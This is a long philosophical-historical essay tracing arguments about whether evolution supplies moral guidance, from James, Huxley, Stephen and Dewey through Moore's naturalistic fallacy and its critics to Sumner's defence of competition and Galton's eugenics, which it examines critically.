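In *Remarks on Spencer's Definition of Mind as Correspondence* (1878), the American philosopher and psychologist William James criticised Spencer's description of mental life as the adjustment of inner relations to outer ones. James pointed out that this formula needs a standard for telling good adjustments from bad ones, since foolish thoughts are also responses to the world. Spencer's standard was survival. James replied that people have many other interests, and that these affect who survives. Storytellers, musicians and people who are merely charming have always found others to support them, however badly they would cope with cold and hunger alone.

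James went further a year later in *Are We Automata?* (1879), which attacked the theory that consciousness is a by-product of the brain with no influence on what the body does. To show that consciousness is useful, he had to say what "useful" means. He argued that a reaction is useful only in relation to some goal, and that physical processes do not set goals. The carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen in an animal combine as readily in a corpse as in a living body, and neither result is a success or a failure for the atoms. Calling one state better than another requires comparing them, and James held that only a conscious mind can do that.

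James applied this argument to survival. Darwin, he wrote, took it as an axiom that survival is the essential good for all living things. James replied that variation and natural selection produce survival only as one physical result among thousands, and "can in no sense be said to intend it". Survival becomes a good when a mind takes it as one, whether that mind is Darwin's or that of an animal that wants to live. To show the need for a standard, James compared the brain of Bismarck, the German chancellor, with that of a suicidal maniac. Each works perfectly towards its own end, so anyone who ranks one above the other has already chosen an end to measure them by.

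A biologist can reasonably object that "useful" has a narrower sense. Thick fur is useful to a fox in a cold climate because foxes with thick fur leave more offspring there, and this is true whether or not any mind cares about foxes. James's argument does not apply to that sense. But the narrower sense is purely descriptive, so a writer who says that the fur, or the fox's survival, is a good thing has added a value judgment. A century later, the British philosopher Mary Midgley made a related objection to the idea that survival is the purpose of life.

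James also made a stronger claim, that a mind's verdict about what is good is "an absolute fiat or decree". If the judge is a maggot, he said, the suicide's brain is the better one. His point that survival is not a goal of the evolutionary process does not depend on this view of goodness. Selection sets no goals even if some things are good or bad whatever anyone decrees, as many people think torture is bad however much the torturer approves of it.

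By the mid-1880s the distinction had reached a popular audience. *Ethics and the Development Theory*, an article in the July 1885 issue of the American magazine Popular Science Monthly, described natural selection as "a law of Nature, not of morals". The volume's index lists the author as Georg von Gizycki, though it misspells his surname. He was a philosopher in Berlin who was sympathetic to an ethics informed by evolution, so the theory's opponents were not the only ones to draw the distinction.

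### Huxley's lecture

The best-known objection came from the English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, one of Darwin's closest allies, who had defended evolution in public for more than thirty years when he lectured on "Evolution and Ethics" at Oxford in May 1893. In the central passages, which a modern edition reprints as *Ethics Opposes the Biological Struggle for Existence*, he accused those who drew an ethics from evolution of two fallacies.

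One fallacy was to treat an account of how the moral sentiments arose as a reason for following them. Sidgwick and Huxley both rejected this inference. Huxley, who thought such accounts were on the right track, added that immoral sentiments evolved too, so an evolutionary defence of kindness would equally defend theft. He wrote that "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". He compared the moral sentiments to the sense of beauty. Biologists might one day explain how that sense evolved, but the explanation would not make anything more beautiful or more ugly.

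The other fallacy came from the phrase "survival of the fittest". Wallace had recommended it to Darwin because it removed the suggestion of a mind choosing, but Huxley pointed out that "fittest" suggests "best", and that "best" has a moral flavour. In nature, what counts as fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might eventually be lichens, diatoms (single-celled algae) and the microscopic organisms that colour snow red. If it grew hotter, the Thames valley might suit only the animals of a tropical jungle. Moore used the cooling earth to make the same point ten years later.

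Huxley's lecture was mainly negative up to this point, but he also concluded that the ethical progress of society depends on combating the "cosmic process", his term for the course of nature. He said that social progress means checking this process at every step and replacing it with an "ethical process". In the ethical process, people restrain themselves and help others, with the aim of "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". He directed this against what he called the fanatical individualism of his time, whose supporters doubted whether a community could rightly compel its members to contribute to its upkeep.

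### The garden and the colony

Critics found this paradoxical, since Huxley had always insisted that human beings are part of nature. He answered them the following year in the "Prolegomena", a long introductory essay in *Evolution and Ethics and Other Essays*. In it he described the land around his house on the Sussex coast. Grass, weeds and gorse had covered the downs for thousands of years because they were the plants best suited to the conditions there, and he stressed that they were the fittest only in that respect. A few years earlier someone had walled off a patch, cleared it and planted a garden. If the gardener left, the native weeds would choke the fruit and flowers.

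In the struggle for existence, plants become fitted to their conditions. A gardener instead changes the conditions to suit the plants he wants, limiting their numbers and giving each one enough room, food and shelter. He can still improve the plants without the struggle by choosing which to breed from, as people did when they turned wild kale into cabbage. The example weakens a common argument for leaving the poor to struggle, that no species can improve without ruthless competition. Breeders produce change without such competition, provided they select for heritable traits.

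Huxley then asked whether a ruler could run a human society like a garden. He imagined English colonists landing in Tasmania under an administrator as far above them in intelligence as people are above cattle. The administrator would clear away the native "rivals", including people, and then give every colonist food, shelter and legal protection. As the colonists multiplied, food would run short, and a ruler guided only by science would have to kill the sick, the old and the surplus infants, as a gardener pulls up excess plants.

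Huxley rejected this programme for two reasons. First, he thought nobody was wise enough to carry it out. He doubted that even the keenest judge of character, shown a hundred children under fourteen, could pick out those who would become useful citizens. Many qualities also lead to success or ruin depending on circumstances. Generosity that is admired in a rich man may bankrupt a poor one, and the daring of a successful soldier might in other conditions have brought him to the gallows. Second, Huxley thought the programme would destroy the sympathy that holds society together, because people who practised it would have to train themselves out of natural affection.

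Huxley was much less troubled by the fate of the Tasmanians. In his story their removal is a step in laying out the garden, yet British colonisation had killed most of the island's Aboriginal people within a few decades. Calling the colony a garden does not justify what the colonists did to establish it. The gardener's ideal needs a moral defence as much as the weeds' success does, and Huxley gave none for removing the Tasmanians.

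Huxley also argued that the supposed struggle among Englishmen was not improving the nation, because most competition in a civilised country is for enjoyment, not for the means of staying alive. Even on a generous estimate, he thought, only about 5% of the population was poor enough for anything like a natural struggle, and these people had children before it killed them. He compared this to a breeder taking the worst 50 of his 1,000 sheep, leaving them on barren land until the weakest starved, and then returning the survivors to the flock. He added that the poor were increasing faster than the rich despite their higher infant mortality. If so, the poor were the fitter group by number of descendants, and anyone who wanted selection to favour the prosperous wanted a different result from the one it was producing.

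### Could nature produce its own opponent?

Spencer recognised himself in the attack on individualism and replied in August 1893 in a letter to the Athenæum, a London weekly. Goslee (2004) recounts the exchange in *Evolution, Ethics, and Equivocation*, a study of the lecture and its reviewers. Spencer collected passages from his own books to show that he had long supported social restraints on self-assertion and had described parental altruism as essential from the dawn of life. He then argued that ethical man is himself a product of the cosmic process, and asked what else could have produced him.

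An anonymous reviewer in the same weekly had already raised the problem. In a note to the lecture, Huxley had compared the ethical process to the governor of a steam engine, which keeps the engine from running too fast. The reviewer replied that a governor's function is to adjust the engine for the best results, not to oppose it.

Huxley denied that it was contradictory for one part of nature to resist the rest. If logic forbade this, he wrote in the Prolegomena, "I am sorry for logic", because it plainly happens. He gave the example of the Forth Bridge, which nature produced through engineers and which wind and tide are always wearing down. In a simpler example, a man trying to break a piece of string pulls with one arm against the other, although both draw their energy from the same body.

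These examples answer Spencer if "cosmic process" means the struggle of individuals for the means of life, because a trait that arises within a population can reduce that struggle. But Huxley also used the phrase for everything that happens in nature. In that sense nobody can combat the cosmic process, because combating it is also part of nature, just as people who feed the sick are not suspending natural selection. His slogan sounds grander than his argument because it shifts between the two meanings.

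The string shows that such opposition is possible but doesn't explain how selection could produce creatures that restrain their own competition. The Prolegomena offer an explanation. Families that stayed together longer could defend themselves better, which gave them an advantage over others. Human beings are also exceptional mimics who pick up one another's feelings without trying. They come to judge their own acts as others would, and so acquire a conscience. Restraint within the group then makes it stronger against outsiders.

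This account leaves open Darwin's problem of how self-sacrifice could spread within a tribe. Sidgwick had added that a whole tribe was very unlikely to vary in that direction at once by chance. Huxley's emphasis on families points towards an answer, since relatives tend to share heritable traits, but he did not work it out. Even so, a product of selection can work against selection. For example, selection may preserve a large brain because it helps its owner find food and allies, and the owner may then use it to invent contraception.

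Huxley's earlier theory of mind makes his position more awkward. He was a leading defender of the view James had attacked in 1879, and had called human beings "conscious automata" whose thoughts are effects of changes in the brain. If thoughts have no effects of their own, the gardener's ideal of a garden cannot move his spade. Huxley could reply that the brain state accompanying the ideal moves the spade. That would preserve the causal account, but it would also make his talk of pitting man against nature largely a figure of speech.

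So Huxley can explain, at least in outline, how nature produced creatures that resist parts of it, but this doesn't settle whether they ought to resist. The Spectator's *Professor Huxley on Ethics and Cosmic Forces* (1893) agreed that nobody should take morality from the forces of physical nature, but complained that he had not made his own ethical assumptions fully clear. The Catholic biologist St George Mivart, whose review Goslee also discusses, asked where Huxley's unconditional commands came from and hoped that he would trace them to God. Huxley did not need to do so, because he could show that evolution supplies no reason to prefer good to evil without saying what does.

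Huxley's advice to combat nature goes beyond that negative point. If the cosmic process has no relation to moral ends, as he said, then the fact that something is natural is no more a reason to resist it than to imitate it. Smallpox and a mother's care for her child are both natural, and people should fight the one and encourage the other because of what each does. Huxley seems to have recognised this by 1894, when he wrote in the Prolegomena that a society which gave up all self-assertion would fall to its enemies, and that a gardener could hardly follow the golden rule in dealing with slugs. Goslee regards the Prolegomena as more a rebuttal of the lecture than an introduction to it. That is a little strong, since Huxley had already conceded in the lecture that our "cosmic nature" is largely necessary to keep us alive, but he certainly moved from calling for combat to asking for balance.

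### Stephen's defence of struggle

The critic and philosopher Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), thought Huxley had misdescribed the struggle. A wolf that eats a sheep is not ruthless, he argued, because it has no idea what the sheep feels. Nor is nature a fight that ends with one winner, since each species depends on others. If the wolves ate all the sheep and the sheep ate all the grass, all three would be gone. The young of higher animals also depend on parents who run risks for them. A bird that deserts her nest escapes many dangers, but if every bird did so, the species would not outlast a generation. The Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin had already begun answering an earlier essay of Huxley's with evidence of cooperation among animals.

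Stephen holds that morality extends these alliances from the family to larger groups. When a person helps others because he cares about their happiness, the motive is new, but selection often already favoured the act itself. Morality is therefore a development of the cosmic process rather than a reversal of it. This is a fair correction to Huxley's claim that virtue is in all respects contrary to what succeeds in nature.

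Stephen also had a good answer to the complaint that medicine fills the world with weaklings. Preventing smallpox saves some weak children, but it also spares strong ones an illness that might have weakened them. He argued that anyone who claimed the race was deteriorating would have to show that medicine gave feebler people an advantage over others, and he saw no reason to expect that. The formula for natural selection supports his reasoning, since two variants keep the same shares of the population if medicine raises their fitness by the same proportion. But the shares do change if medicine helps one variant more, as treatment for a hereditary disease may, so Stephen was too confident that this could never happen.

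His moral conclusions are much weaker. He began by saying that the struggle for existence is a condition morality has to take into account, and that moral terms do not apply to it. Yet he then called the preservation of the fittest "surely a good thing" and the dying out of the unfit "hardly a bad thing". He denied that any quality that weakened the race could be moral, and inferred that charity is immoral if it fosters what he called a degraded class. He condemned the methods by which Europeans had destroyed Native Americans, but asked whether it was better for a country to hold a million "red men" or twenty million "civilised whites", as if the answer were obvious.

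Sidgwick's distinction between being and well-being counts against all of this. A population can be vigorous or numerous without that showing that its members live well, let alone that they were entitled to the land. The Scottish philosopher Andrew Seth recognized what Stephen's standard implied in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893). In a passage that Goslee quotes, he wrote that on such a theory whatever survives is good, and evil is only "what once was fittest, but is so no longer".

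### Dewey on fitness in society

The American philosopher John Dewey returned to the dispute in *Evolution and Ethics*, an essay in The Monist in 1898. He began with Huxley's garden, arguing that the gardener uses one part of nature to control another rather than opposing nature as a whole. The plants may not be native to that patch of Sussex, but the sunlight, water and soil that keep them alive are as natural as the weeds. For Dewey, moral effort is real, and a society that stopped making it would decline, as an untended garden does. This effort rearranges natural conditions, including human impulses, which provide the material for both good and bad conduct.

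Dewey then examined Huxley's contrast between those who are fittest under all the conditions they face and those who are ethically best. He replied that the conditions of human life include other people and their habits, demands and ideals. The strength and cunning that suit a solitary hunter may lead to prison or disgrace in a town, so in practice the unfit person is the antisocial one. Because societies change, people who can adjust to new arrangements are also fitter than those who can live only under the present ones.

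Dewey used this to answer the fear that caring for the weak makes a society less fit. Human children are helpless for many years, and looking after them taught people foresight and cooperation, which strengthened the groups that practised them. He thought that care for the sick and dependent had similar benefits. He also pointed out that selection among human beings need not kill anyone, because approval and disapproval encourage some ways of acting and lead people to give up others.

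Dewey's account describes how people live better than Huxley's or Stephen's does. It explains why strength or ruthlessness is often a poor strategy in society, and it removes the need to choose between morality and nature. But "fit" no longer has its biological meaning here. A respected, public-spirited woman is socially fit in Dewey's sense even if she leaves no descendants. And a habit may spread because people approve of it, whether or not those who have it leave more offspring.

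Dewey concluded that whatever is fittest in relation to the whole of the conditions is also best. This conclusion needs a premise about which societies are worth fitting into. In the American South before the Civil War, a slave-owning planter met his neighbours' demands, while an abolitionist risked being driven out of town. Dewey could reply that slavery was failing and that the abolitionist was better suited to the society that followed. But if the South had won the war and kept slavery for another century, the abolitionist would have been unfit, though slavery would have been just as wrong.

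## Moore's charge of fallacy and the replies to it, from 1903

Dewey's conclusion that the fittest is also the best could mean that whatever fits the whole of its conditions is also good, or that being good consists in fitting them. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that almost every book on ethics confuses these two kinds of claim. He called the confusion the naturalistic fallacy and spent §§29–34 on arguments from evolution, with Spencer as his main example.

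### The open question argument

In Moore's sense, to define a thing is to state its parts. *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of the *Principia*, gives the colour yellow as an example of something that nobody can define in this way, because it has no parts. A physicist can describe the light that reaches our eyes when we see yellow, but people knew the colour long before anyone discovered light waves, and the waves are not what they meant by the word. Moore thought goodness was simple in the same way. All good things may also be pleasant, just as all yellow things affect light in a certain way. A philosopher who shows this has found something that accompanies goodness, and he commits the naturalistic fallacy if he thinks he has found what goodness is.

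To show that this is a mistake, Moore used what philosophers now call the open question argument. His own example is the theory that "good" means "what we desire to desire". We can grant that we desire to desire something, and still ask whether it is good that we do. Applied to evolution, the argument runs:

1. Suppose that "good" means "more evolved".
2. Then anyone who asks whether more evolved conduct is good is only asking whether more evolved conduct is more evolved.
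3. But that is not what they are asking. They understand the question and may not know the answer.
4. Therefore "good" does not mean "more evolved".

Sidgwick's example of the factory worker shows how natural the question is. Someone can agree that a society of specialised workers came later than one of hunters and is more complex, and still wonder whether people live better in it.

Moore also considered the view that nature fixes what is good, taking health as the most plausible example. He argued in *Naturalistic Ethics* that defining health as whatever evolution preserves and whatever helps an organism survive amounts to defining it as the organism's normal state. On that definition, he said, it isn't obvious that health is always good, since the excellence of Socrates and Shakespeare was abnormal. He did not deny that health is good, but he objected that the everyday word already implies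 approval, so a writer who defines it biologically and keeps the approval has not argued that health in the biological sense is good. Moore added that what is necessary for survival need not be better than what is useless for it. He suggested that, for all anyone has shown, life may be worth living only because it allows us to study metaphysics.

Even if the open question argument succeeds, more evolved conduct could always be good, just as oranges can be yellow although "orange" and "yellow" mean different things. But this would be a discovery about such conduct, and it would need evidence.

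### Moore's reading of Spencer

Moore attacked the doctrine that evolution shows us the direction in which we are developing and "thereby and for that reason" shows us the direction in which we ought to develop. He admitted in *Naturalistic Ethics* that Spencer was not the clearest example. The French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau was a clearer one but less well known.

Before turning to Spencer, Moore explained why people took "survival of the fittest" to mean more than the survival of the fittest to survive. Human beings, whom we call the higher species, had survived, and Europeans, who called themselves a higher race, were outlasting Native Americans. "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us," Moore remarked. People then took Darwin's theory to explain how the higher outlasts the lower, though the theory contains no such ranking. Moore thought the theory had great value because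 it identifies the causes of certain biological effects, and he denied only that it can show whether those effects are good. Later critics, by contrast, complained that "the fittest to survive" makes natural selection an empty idea.

Moore's case against Spencer rests largely on one passage in *The Data of Ethics*. Summing up his first two chapters, Spencer wrote that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as it becomes less warlike and more cooperative. Moore objected that the chapters had tried to prove only that such conduct is more evolved. None of Spencer's premises mentioned ethical sanction, and he gave no sign of noticing that he had left out the most important step. Moore inferred that Spencer was influenced by the idea that "better" means "more evolved". He did not claim that this was Spencer's settled view, because he found Spencer's language too loose to support that.

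Spencer argues differently in his third chapter, where he makes everything depend on whether life brings more pleasure than pain. Moore accepted that this makes Spencer a hedonist, someone who holds that only pleasure is good in itself, but argued that he was not a consistent one. Spencer thought that more evolved conduct was shown to be better if it produced more life and life was pleasant on balance. Moore replied that a small amount of intense life might contain more pleasure than a much larger amount that was barely worth living.

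Suppose that two people are equally active from year to year. One lives for 90 years with a surplus of one unit of pleasure a year, and the other lives for 30 years with a surplus of five. Their totals are 90 and 150 units. Both lives are worth living, so Spencer's two conditions favour conduct that leads to the longer one, whereas a hedonist has to prefer the shorter. If the two conditions are enough, Spencer must value the quantity of life for its own sake as well as for the pleasure in it.

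Spencer could answer that he measured life by breadth as well as length, and that a more intense life is broader. But by breadth he meant the amount and variety of activity, and a busy life can be miserable. His ranking would agree with the hedonist's in every case only if he measured breadth by enjoyment. "More evolved" would then mean "more pleasant", and studying animals and societies would not help us decide which conduct is better.

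### Whether Moore misread him

David Weinstein, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Spencer, thinks that Moore's verdict was wrong and has done lasting damage to Spencer's reputation. By his account, the phrase "survival of the fittest" led Moore to conclude that Spencer had conflated the ability to survive with goodness. Weinstein replies that Spencer was a utilitarian. He cites the 1863 letter to Mill and Spencer's answer to Huxley, where Spencer insisted that "fittest" and "best" are not equivalent and agreed that human beings put an "ethical check" on the struggle for existence. Weinstein also notes that several philosophers of the time read Spencer as a utilitarian. A German study of 1907 called him an evolutionary hedonist rather than an ethical evolutionist.

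Most of this evidence fits Moore's reading as well as Weinstein's. Moore wrote that Spencer's main view, the one "of which he is most clearly and most often conscious", was that pleasure is the sole good and the direction of evolution is the best guide to getting it. He also said that people could hold this view without fallacy. He discussed "survival of the fittest" as a name for Darwin's theory, and took his evidence against Spencer from *The Data of Ethics*. Weinstein is therefore attacking a cruder charge than Moore made.

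Two of Moore's accusations still need an answer. The first concerns Spencer's passage about ethical sanction. Moore was right about the wording, but Spencer supplied the missing premise in the next chapter and drew attention to it, so the fault seems to lie mainly in the order of his argument. Moore also suspected Spencer of thinking that "good" simply means "pleasant", which would be the naturalistic fallacy with pleasure in place of evolution. Showing that Spencer was a utilitarian does not answer this second accusation. Spencer did write that virtue cannot be defined except in terms of happiness, and he argued that calling painful conduct good and pleasant conduct bad leads to absurdities. Someone who took "good" to mean "pleasant" might well say this, but so might someone who merely found it obvious that pleasure is good, so I doubt that the text can settle what Spencer meant.

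### A law and a piece of history

Moore found no fallacy in treating evolution as progress on the whole, as a criterion of goodness, or as a guide to what people can achieve, but he argued that none of these views makes evolution very important. People can judge that evolution has been progress only by judging its particular products, so they can't use that conclusion to assess those products. Similarly, a student who has worked out her average mark can't use the average to find out how she did in history.

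Degree of evolution might serve as a criterion of goodness if pleasure were the only good, but Moore thought there were many goods. Sinclair (2019) notes in *The Naturalistic Fallacy and the History of Metaethics* that Moore most valued the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beauty. It is hard to believe that all of these goods vary with how evolved a thing is.

Moore then argued in *Naturalistic Ethics* that these views give evolution little importance. Since his contemporaries gave it so much, he concluded that they must typically hold the fallacious view, which treats the mere direction of evolution as a reason to follow it. This inference is weak. Spencer thought evolution important to ethics largely because he believed that it went together with happiness, and he may have been wrong about that without being confused about what "good" means.

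Moore had a better argument, which does not depend on any theory of what "good" means. He said that natural selection is a law, meaning that certain results always follow under certain conditions. Evolution in Spencer's sense, the development of higher forms from lower ones, occurred on earth because conditions there happened to be suitable. Under other conditions, the same law would produce decline, or the extinction of the human race. Similarly, gravity makes a river run south only where the land slopes south, so the river's direction is not itself a law of nature.

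Spencer should have found this hard to deny. He had pointed out that many parasites are degraded descendants of more complex animals, and natural selection explains their decline as well as it explains the human brain. But he would have rejected Moore's description of evolution as "a temporary accident". In *First Principles* (1862) he had tried to derive evolution from physics, arguing that force acts unevenly and therefore makes everything in the universe more varied and complex. Moore didn't discuss that derivation. Spencer also expected the process to end in an equilibrium and then reverse, however, as the Stanford entry notes. So even on his theory, anyone who took the direction of change as a guide to conduct would eventually have to favor dissolution.

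Moore thought that people confused the law of natural selection with the history of human development because together they seemed to provide a universal law of improvement, which people then thought they ought to obey. Human development looks desirable but has happened only once, as far as we know, while natural selection holds everywhere but produces parasites as readily as intelligent beings.

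### Frankena and the missing premise

The American philosopher William Frankena published a short and influential reply, *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, in 1939. According to Michael Ridge's *Moral Non-Naturalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankena argued that a fallacy is an error in reasoning and that the arguments Moore attacked need not contain one. Someone who says that some conduct is good because it is more evolved is probably relying on an unstated premise that whatever is more evolved is good. That premise may be false, but relying on a false premise is not an error in reasoning.

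Frankena also objected that Moore could not assume that definitions of goodness are mistaken. A naturalist identifies goodness with a property that the sciences can study, and might say that "good" means "conducive to survival". Accusing him of the naturalistic fallacy does not answer him, because the dispute is about whether his definition is a mistake.

Moore later became unhappy with his account. Sinclair quotes his unfinished preface to a second edition of the *Principia*, published only in 1993, in which he called the account "a mass of confusions", though he still thought it contained something true and important. He also conceded that he had used "fallacy" in an extended and perhaps improper sense. The term has since gained wider use. PhilPapers' *the naturalistic fallacy* lists three uses: defining moral concepts in non-moral terms, identifying moral properties with non-moral ones,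 and deriving an "ought" from an "is", which is Hume's point and not Moore's.

The open question argument was Moore's attempt to prove what Frankena accused him of assuming. Sinclair shows that it runs into a similar difficulty, because it is unclear what makes a question open. If a question is open when the meanings of its words do not settle it, a naturalist who thinks that "good" means "more evolved" will deny that "Is more evolved conduct good?" is open. If a question is open when people who understand its words cannot answer it at once, some questions are open even though the meanings of their words settle them. For example, most people have to stop and think about "Is my father's father's brother's son my father's cousin?"

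Ridge describes a more modest version that avoids the difficulty. The question seems open to people who know how to use the word "good", and on this version the simplest explanation is that it really is open. A naturalist can accept that the question seems open and look for another explanation. People follow rules of grammar that they would not recognise written down, and perhaps they also follow hidden rules for the use of "good".

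This leaves only a presumption against the definition, though a strong one in the case of "more evolved". The question about the cousin can be settled quickly by checking a family tree. But two people can agree about when a kind of conduct evolved, how complex it is and how many descendants it leaves, and still disagree for years about whether it is good, even though both understand the words they are using.

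A defender of evolutionary ethics may give up the definition and keep Frankena's extra premise as a claim about the world. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross tested such a claim in the same year, in *Naturalistic Definitions of 'Right'*, part of his *Foundations of Ethics*. He distinguished what "right" means from what makes acts right, and complained that evolutionary writers seldom did so. He argued that calling an act more evolved means that it comes later in a process of development and is more complex, and that neither is what we mean by "right". This leaves open whether either could be what makes an act right.

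Ross granted that more evolved acts are often better. He believed that human beings had gradually come to care about more than themselves and their offspring, so later acts tended to promote a wider good. But if so, those acts are right because of the good they do, not because they came later. A Bronze Age villager who fed a starving stranger acted as well as someone who does so today. This argument does not depend on Ross's optimistic history of morals or on goodness being indefinable.

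### Prior and the price of a definition

In *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, the first chapter of a book published in 1949, the New Zealand philosopher Arthur Prior thought that Moore had refuted only inconsistent naturalists. His example was someone who announces, as an important truth, that nothing is good except what promotes survival, and who, when asked how he can be so sure, replies that this is what "good" means. By that definition, he has announced only that nothing promotes survival except what promotes survival, which nobody denies. He is inconsistent because he wants his claim to be both important and impossible to contradict, and a definition cannot make it both.

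This objection is older than Moore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the "Barren Tautology Argument" and distinguishes it from the open question argument, which Moore invented. Moore probably got the older argument from Sidgwick, and Prior traced it to the seventeenth-century philosopher Ralph Cudworth.

Some naturalists answer that a definition makes only one ethical statement trivial. If "good" means "conducive to survival", the statement that pleasure is good is still informative and may be false. Prior replied that the trivial statement is the one the definition was meant to prove.

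Prior saw two ways for a naturalist to become consistent. The naturalist can stop defining "good" as "promoting survival" and still claim that only what promotes survival is good, while admitting that people who disagree are not contradicting themselves. Or he can keep the definition and admit that nothing follows from it about what is worth doing. He would then hold that there is no goodness beyond the promotion of survival, and Prior suggested that he call his subject "Biological Strategy" instead of ethics. He could also explain why the question still seems open to everyone else. People use "good" for what is pleasant, customary, desired or conducive to survival, and when they consider one of these meanings, the others are still at the back of their minds.

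So survival as a standard can escape Moore's argument, but it then loses its authority. An expert in biological strategy could advise a couple on how to have as many descendants as possible, much as a chess manual explains how to win. If the couple preferred to have one child and more time for each other, the expert would have no grounds for calling them mistaken. Moore had made much the same point about definitions in general, arguing that people have no reason to engage in a kind of conduct just because a certain word is used for it.

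### Water and H2O

Later naturalists gave up the claim that "good" means the same as some scientific term. People used the word "water" for thousands of years before anyone knew chemistry, and they could have understood the word and still asked whether water was H2O. The two terms differ in meaning, yet water is H2O. In the same way, "good" and some scientific term might differ in meaning and still name the same property. Moore ruled this out because, as Sinclair explains, he believed that the meaning of a word is the thing it stands for. If Moore was wrong about that, an open question shows at most that two terms differ in meaning.

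I think this is the most serious of the replies, and it means that Moore did not rule out every biological theory of goodness. It is controversial, though. Ridge notes in his entry that it relies on a theory of how words get attached to things, and that applying this theory to moral words takes further argument. Even if the theory applies, it shows only that goodness could be identical to a biological property. Chemists had evidence for identifying water with H2O, since what people called water turned out to consist mostly of H2O, and this explained how it behaved.

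A defender of survival would have to show something comparable about the things we call good, but obvious examples count against him. We admire a childless nurse who dies caring for strangers and condemn a man who has many children by rape, although only he leaves descendants. The defender may reply that some of our judgements are mistaken, as people are sometimes mistaken about whether a clear liquid is water. But the more judgements he rejects, the less reason he has to think he has found the property we were talking about. He might appeal to the survival of the group instead of the individual, which would explain why we admire the nurse but not why we condemn a tribe that flourishes by exterminating its neighbours.

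Other philosophers accept that the question is open but reject Moore's explanation of why. According to non-cognitivists such as the English philosopher A. J. Ayer, calling something good expresses approval of it and does not describe it. A person who grants that some conduct is more evolved has not yet decided whether to approve of it, so the question stays open however much biology the person learns. According to Ridge's entry, non-cognitivists eventually benefited at least as much from the open question argument as Moore's own followers did.

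McPherson (2015), in *Open question argument*, reports that the most influential defenders of the argument now similarly connect it with the role ethical concepts play in deciding what to do. If a woman choosing between two careers learns that one would probably leave her with more grandchildren, she still has to decide whether that is a reason to choose it.

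## Opposed programmes drawn from evolution, 1883–1967

Moore and his successors asked whether anyone could validly draw moral guidance from evolution. Many people drew such guidance without settling that question, and their conclusions allow a more practical test. If the facts of evolution support some course of action, people who know the biology should tend to agree about what it is. But between the 1880s and the 1960s, writers who started from similar biology variously used it to recommend free markets, socialism, war and peace.

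All of these programmes needed a premise to connect the biology with the policy, and their proponents usually left it unstated. Stewart-Williams, in *Darwin Meets Socrates* (2004), describes two that would work. One is that nature's way is good in itself, so people should not go against it. The other is that selection brings progress, which people have reason to want whatever they think of nature. Most of the writers below relied on the second, but they disagreed about what progress was.

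### Sumner's defence of competition

The American sociologist William Graham Sumner, in *The Challenge of Facts*, gave one of the best-known arguments against interfering with competition. Albert Keller, who edited the 1914 collection containing the essay, judged from the handwriting or style that Sumner wrote it in the 1880s.

Sumner began with scarcity. A man with a spade might grow twenty times as much as a man with a pointed stick, but he needs something to eat while he makes the spade. Sumner thought civilisation depended on such products of past labour, which he called capital. Because population tends to outgrow the means of subsistence, people compete. He called competition a law of nature, and wrote that nature gives her rewards to the fittest. He argued that if the law protects what each person produces, people are rewarded in proportion to their work. A government that wants more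 equality can only take from those who have done better and give to those who have done worse. He therefore saw only two options: "liberty, inequality, survival of the fittest; not-liberty, equality, survival of the unfittest". Like Spencer, he opposed poor laws, which he thought would produce a large population living in misery.

Sumner's biological claim is that the struggle for existence rewards energy and ability, and his policy is to protect property and end public relief. He came close to stating his bridge premise when he said that justice means each person enjoying the fruit of his own labour and self-denial. Someone could believe this without knowing any biology. The appeal to nature makes the policy sound unavoidable, but Sumner wrote because he feared that governments would choose a different one.

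Sumner's "fittest" also differ from Darwin's. He expected poor relief to let the poor multiply. If so, relief would make them fitter in the biological sense, and "survival of the unfittest" can only mean the survival of people he thought less deserving. Nature also doesn't decide who wins an economic contest, since a legislature can change who succeeds by changing the rules. Sumner himself observed that civil law turns competition from violence into industry, so that the best-trained man wins and not "the man of the heaviest fist".

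Even admirers of competition disagreed about inheritance. Sumner defended the right to leave property to one's children, although heirs have not worked for it. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie praised competition because it "insures the survival of the fittest in every department", but he wanted higher taxes on inheritance, as the historian Naomi Beck notes in *Social Darwinism*.

### Eugenics

Darwin's cousin Francis Galton introduced the word "eugenics" in 1883. In *Eugenics*, a lecture to the Sociological Society in London, Galton (1904) described it as the science of the influences that improve a race's inborn qualities. To explain "improve", he imagined a philosophical sparrow collecting moral opinions from the animals in a zoo at night. Predators and their prey would disagree. Most animals might vote for maternal affection, but most fish and the cuckoo would object. Galton thought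 they would all agree, though, that it is better to be healthy than sick, vigorous than weak, and well fitted than ill fitted for one's part in life. Eugenics would represent each class or sect by its best specimens in this sense, and leave them to work out their common civilisation.

Galton's biological claims were that health, energy and ability are largely inborn, and that high civilisation tends to reduce the fertility of the upper classes. His policy was to get the "useful classes" to contribute more than their share to the next generation by spreading knowledge of heredity, compiling a "golden book" of thriving families, and encouraging social disapproval of unsuitable marriages. He thought people could do quickly and kindly what nature does slowly and ruthlessly, and he wrote of man, "As it lies within his power, so it becomes his duty".

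Being able to do something does not make it a duty. People could also breed a more obedient population, and that does not oblige them to do it. Galton needs the premise that a population with more of the qualities he admired is better, and that this justifies interfering in who marries whom. His fable doesn't support that premise, because the animals agree only that it is better to be a good specimen of one's own kind. This could apply to tapeworms too, but it would not follow that there should be more tapeworms. When Galton spoke of "useful classes", he was ranking kinds of people against one another, which the animals could not agree to do.

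Galton also presented eugenics as cooperation with nature. But if the useful classes were having fewer children, and their usefulness was inborn, then natural selection was working against the qualities he valued, and he wanted to reverse it.

Some of his audience doubted the biology as well. The psychiatrist Henry Maudsley pointed out that none of Shakespeare's brothers distinguished himself. Galton had praised the Chinese custom of honouring the parents of distinguished people, and another physician, Dr Mercier, asked whether we should then hang the parents of murderers. Galton warned against hasty action, but later eugenicists used force. Many American states passed compulsory sterilisation laws, the Supreme Court upheld one of them in 1927, and Nazi Germany adopted its own in 1933. Galton had not proposed compulsion in his lecture, but his premise does not rule it out.

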